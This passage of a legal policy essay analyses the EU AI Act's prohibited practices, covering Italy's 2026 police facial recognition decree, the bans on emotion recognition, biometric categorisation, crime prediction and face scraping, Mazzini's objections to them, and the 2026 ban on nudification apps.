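Italy has now tested the exceptions with a draft decree on police use of AI, which its government sent to parliament on 24 June 2026 (Camera dei Deputati, *Atto del Governo n. 418*, 2026). Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, criticised the draft's weak controls and singled out its provisions on live identification and on databases of the faces of everyone at public events. The criminologist Gabriele Baratto was especially concerned about retrospective facial recognition. In an interview summarised in eCrime's *Baratto*, he said that privacy safeguards stop exceptional measures from gradually becoming ordinary surveillance.

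Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the EU warned Italy at the end of July that using AI to monitor citizens would break the Act. On 4 August, the Italian government approved an amended facial recognition decree. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) links the changes to the EU's warning, and Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) says they mainly concerned the collection of biometric data in public places.

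The result, Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, took effect on 30 September. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) explains that it lets the police use live identification in specified cases with judicial authorisation, and forbids them from building biometric databases by mass scraping of the web. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a legal news summary, adds that the police may look for people against whom there is sufficient evidence of certain offences identified by EU law and, in specified cases, for fugitives.

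As described, the rule for suspects follows the Act's third exception. The rule for fugitives follows it only if it is limited to the 16 offences and applies the four-year threshold, which would exclude a convicted burglar on the run.

Authorisation is more contentious. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) presents checks by both a prosecutor and a judge as a safeguard. Cavalli (2026), in *Ecco il decreto 160*, objects that the prosecutor comes in only after twelve hours and the judge up to three days later. If this timetable applies only to emergencies, it may be compatible with the Act, which gives the police 24 hours to request authorisation and sets no deadline for the decision. If it is the ordinary procedure, it would be illegal, because the Act requires approval beforehand.

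In a 2021 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to telephone data. If the same reasoning applies to live facial recognition, the judge's approval is the one that counts.

Under the decree's rules for events, the police may link images of people's faces to the identity details on their tickets where public order requires it, and use facial recognition if somebody later commits a crime. Studio Cataldi reports that the data are deleted automatically after seven days. Because the identification happens afterwards, it is post RBI, and the ban on live identification does not cover it.

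This is close to the stockpiling that the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe warned about, although the seven-day limit keeps the stockpile small. Until the high-risk rules apply, the main EU constraint is the Law Enforcement Directive. Italy would have to show under the Directive that recording every spectator's face is strictly necessary to catch the few who commit crimes.

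## The bans that Parliament added and Mazzini's objections to them

The European Parliament voted in 2023 to add the remaining four bans in the final Act, which cover emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, crime prediction and the scraping of faces from the internet. Mazzini has publicly objected to the bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. He has made no known statement on the other two.

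### What the four bans cover

The Act forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but may not infer from this that they are happy. The ban does not cover software that infers mood from text. It also does not cover systems that detect fatigue in lorry drivers, because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. The ban protects job applicants and volunteers as well as employees.

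The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that sort people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. For example, a social media platform may not guess its users' politics from their faces and send them matching political messages. The ban does not cover age or gender, so an advertising screen may still choose adverts by the viewer's apparent age.

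The ban on crime prediction applies when a system assesses the risk that a person will commit an offence "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's example is a system that looks for future terrorists by age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Adding information makes such a system lawful only if the addition is substantial and meaningful. The police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to a crime. They may also use it to forecast where burglaries will happen, as long as the software does not use a neighbourhood's crime rate to score individual residents.

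Finally, the Act forbids AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. Scraping is untargeted if it collects as many faces as possible instead of looking for particular people. The police may therefore search the web for one suspect's face, but a company may not collect everybody's photos to let its clients look up strangers. The ban does not cover voice recordings, or face images used to train a system without identifying anyone. If a company completed a database before February 2025 and no longer expands it by scraping, the database has to comply only with data protection law.

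### Parliament's reasons

Parliament briefly explained these bans when its committees approved them in May 2023, describing the practices as "intrusive and discriminatory" and adding that scraping violated human rights and the right to privacy. Campaigners had also pressed for stronger protection. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a paper on Article 5, credits groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights.

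The final Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, give fuller reasons, but Parliament and the Council agreed on that text together. For the ban on emotion recognition, the recitals cite doubts about the science and the weak position of workers and students. They base the ban on crime prediction on the presumption of innocence, and they justify the ban on scraping by saying that it adds to the feeling of mass surveillance. On biometric categorisation, the European Commission's guidelines add that a business might refuse to serve people because software has assigned them to a certain race.

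Parliament did not get everything it wanted in the final Act. The table compares the Act with Parliament's position of June 2023, as described in the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Banned at work and in education |
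| Biometric categorisation | Banned for sensitive traits, including gender and citizenship status | Banned for a shorter list of traits, with exemptions |
| Crime prediction | Banned if based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Facial recognition databases | Untargeted scraping banned | Untargeted scraping banned |

Some campaigners think the final bans are too weak. AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, objects that the police are exempt from the ban on biometric categorisation and may still predict crime from "objective and verifiable facts". The European Commission reads the categorisation exemption more narrowly, mentioning only the labelling and filtering of datasets, such as sorting images of child abuse to help identify the victims. The Act exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the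 area of law enforcement", which allows both readings.

### Mazzini's case against the emotion recognition ban

In the March 2025 conversation that Spence wrote up, Mazzini called the ban "problematic due to its rigidity". He accepted that concerns about privacy and accuracy were valid. His argument rests on three premises:

- Emotion recognition could help in education by supporting students' engagement, personalising their learning and assisting with mental health.
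- The GDPR already regulates profiling and data protection, which makes the ban unnecessary.
- Well-defined and adaptable safeguards would have been better than a blanket prohibition.

Mazzini gave no evidence for the benefits, which depend on whether software can read emotions. According to the recitals, people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express them in the same way. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal blog post, reports that scholars from several fields see no scientific basis for the technology. For example, a maths program that gives pupils easier exercises whenever they look frustrated could mistake a frown of concentration for frustration and make the work too easy for the pupils who are thinking hardest.

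This is a good reason to distrust the product, but it does not explain the scope of the ban. Emotion recognition is no more accurate in a shop, where the Act allows it. The technology may also improve, but the ban will stay until lawmakers change it.

The imbalance of power better explains why the ban covers schools and workplaces. A customer can avoid a shop that analyses her face, but a pupil has to go to school and an employee risks his job by refusing. Mazzini did not address this point. He objected to the ban in both settings, but all his examples came from education.

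Sioli defended the Commission's decision not to ban emotion recognition in a debate in November 2021, which Barros Vale and colleagues summarise. She said that the technology had good uses in health care and connected cars. She conceded that some uses might affect people's autonomy, but thought it would be enough to inform people, who could then decide whether to deal with the business. This works for customers, but not for a twelve-year-old who learns that the classroom camera is analysing her face, because she has no such choice.

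The uses of emotion recognition that Sioli considered good also remain largely legal under the final Act, since doctors may use it when they examine patients and cars may monitor their drivers for fatigue. She was arguing against a much wider ban than the one that passed. Even Benifei agreed with most of what she said on the subject, though he was less optimistic and doubted that disclosure was enough, particularly when public bodies used the technology.

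One of the European Commission's examples shows why the ban makes sense and how rigid it is. Anyone may study at home with a language app that infers emotions, but a school may not require its students to use the same app. The app is equally accurate in both places, and the only difference is that the students cannot refuse. If that difference is the reason for the ban, a school should be able to offer the app as an option when only the student sees the results. The Commission allows something similar when actors or teachers train through role-play, provided that the results cannot affect their grades. But it makes no general exception for voluntary use and says simply that schools may not infer students' interest and attention, which makes Mazzini's complaint persuasive here.

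On mental health, Mazzini noted that the ban does not apply to uses linked to health and safety. The exception is narrower than his remark suggests. Under the guidelines published a month before the interview, therapeutic use requires a CE-marked medical device, and systems that detect depression or burnout at school or work remain illegal. A school may use emotion recognition to help an autistic student, but not to look for depressed pupils. An employer may measure stress only where it creates a specific danger, such as around hazardous chemicals, and may not use the data to judge performance.

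Early detection of depression is probably the most valuable use on Mazzini's list, so the narrow exception strengthens his claim that the ban has a downside. But a wrong diagnosis in a child's school file would also do serious harm, and doubts about accuracy matter more for diagnosis than for a maths program.

Mazzini is partly right about the GDPR, since data protection law does protect pupils, as the French ruling against facial recognition at two high schools showed. But under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification, a condition that the AI Act's definition omits. A camera that measures boredom without identifying anyone may therefore avoid the GDPR's strictest rules.

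Mazzini's argument that the GDPR already applies would also count against the 2021 proposal's ban on social scoring, because the GDPR governs the profiling behind that practice too. An overlap between two laws is a reason against a ban only if the older law already gives enough protection, and Benifei's reply about enforcement applies here as well. The argument is stronger against the ban on face scraping, because the European Commission considers that practice unlawful under data protection law anyway.

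Mazzini did not say which safeguards he had in mind. His team's draft generally required only that people be told about emotion recognition, unless the use was also on the high-risk list. The high-risk rules would be the obvious alternative to a ban, since the Act relies on them for emotion recognition elsewhere. They could improve accuracy and human oversight, but they would not give pupils a way to refuse, and schools would not have to meet them until December 2027 because of the postponement.

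### Detecting race to correct bias

In the second part of Spence's write-up, from April 2025, Mazzini objected to the ban on biometric categorisation. He accepted that race, religion and sexual preference are deeply sensitive, and that inaccurate or inappropriate inferences about them could do harm. But he argued that a system might need to detect race to find and reduce racial bias, and that the ban applies "regardless of context or outcome".

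An exemption in Article 5 answers much of this. It lets companies and authorities label or filter lawfully acquired collections of biometric data, such as photos of faces. Suppose a company develops facial recognition for office doors and suspects that it fails more often for Black employees. Under the exemption, the company can use AI to infer race from the faces in a lawfully acquired set of photos, label them, and compare the error rates. It can then add photos of the group for which the system works worst and retrain it.

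The European Commission's guidelines give this purpose for the exemption. They say that labels may be necessary to ensure that the data represent all groups equally, and that the high-risk rules may even require them. Mazzini was therefore wrong to call the prohibition a blanket ban, at least for ordinary testing and correction of a system before its release.

His objection still applies to systems in use. For example, if the door system inferred each employee's race on arrival and adjusted its settings to make errors equally rare for everyone, it would be categorising individuals, and Article 5 has no exception for good intentions. The case is harder if a company stores a month of images from the door and labels them later to check for bias. This probably counts as labelling a dataset, provided the company was allowed to keep the images, but the guidelines do not specify when a stream of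 images becomes a dataset.

Companies have other ways to check for bias. The European Commission says that the ban does not cover sorting people by skin colour, which may be the more useful measure when a camera works badly with dark skin. This exclusion does not help with speech recognition, since the Commission's example of a banned system infers race from a voice. A call centre could not guess its callers' race to check whether its software understood them equally well, but it could label a lawful set of recordings. It could also ask volunteers to state their ethnicity, because the ban covers only inferences from biometric data.

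Recording ethnicity raises a separate problem under data protection law, which the 2026 amendments have made easier to solve. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for using sensitive data to counter bias. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the processing must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymised data must be insufficient. The company must also limit reuse of the data, secure them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

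The amendments did not change the wording of the ban on biometric categorisation, so it is still illegal to infer the race of individuals with a live system, even if the only aim is to treat them fairly. This restriction is much smaller than the one Mazzini described.

### His criticism of the negotiations

Mazzini saw these bans as part of a wider problem. In March 2025 he said that Parliament and the Council had "kept adding" to the law instead of refining it, which brought more complexity, obligations and, he believed, uncertainty. Both institutions had often started from positions that were already compromises. He added that some policymakers had struggled to distinguish automation from intelligence, while others had focused on extreme, hypothetical risks.

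In April he criticised a tendency to adopt bans before fully understanding their practical effects. He thought this would discourage innovation, especially at start-ups without the resources to deal with uncertain rules. If he were advising on AI policy now, he would start sector by sector. He also suggested that it might have been more manageable to regulate a few clear high-risk uses and build up supervision gradually.

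Mazzini is right that the list grew from four bans to eight, but lawmakers narrowed three of Parliament's four additions before the Act passed. They also included an exemption that addresses most of his example about racial bias, so at least some of them had thought about the practical effects.

His comments about uncertainty have better support. The European Commission's *Relazione feedback consultazione Commissione UE su pratiche vietate e definizione sistemi* (2025), a report on its consultation about the bans and the definition of AI, found particular concern about emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and social scoring. Respondents strongly agreed that they needed clearer guidelines. The report warns that the respondents may not fully represent the people whom AI affects most. The ban on social scoring was already in the 2021 proposal, so Parliament's additions were not the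 only source of uncertainty.

### The ban on nudification apps

The bans in Article 5 are also harder to change than the other risk levels. The Commission can update the list of high-risk uses through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, and Sioli presented this power in 2021 as a way to keep the law up to date. But Parliament and the Council have to amend the Act itself to add a ban.

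The EU added a ban in 2026 on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to global outrage over non-consensual nudes from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. None of the eight existing bans fitted the problem well, because such an app can work without manipulating the victim's behaviour or scoring, identifying or categorising them.

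The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to change deadlines and procedures. The law firm Kennedys wrote in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal left the obligations on prohibited practices unchanged. Spain then suggested a new ban, and the Council of the EU (2026) collected the member states' comments. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the Omnibus. The European Parliament included a ban in its position in March 2026, and the lawmakers reached a deal in May. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, and the ban took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced.

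This was quick for EU legislation, partly because lawmakers could add the ban to a bill already under way instead of needing a separate one.

The amended Article 5 bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material, subject to certain defences in national law. According to the European Parliament, Michael McNamara, one of the members in charge of the amendments, said that nudification apps overwhelmingly affect women and serve to humiliate them.

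Unlike the bans that Mazzini criticised, this one depends partly on safeguards. A company may not sell a system intended to make such material. It may sell a general image generator that could foreseeably make it, but only if the company has adequate measures to prevent this and to correct any misuse that it observes or that others report. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. The rule gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards, which is closer to what Mazzini wanted for emotion recognition. He has made no known comment on this ban or on the other 2026 amendments.
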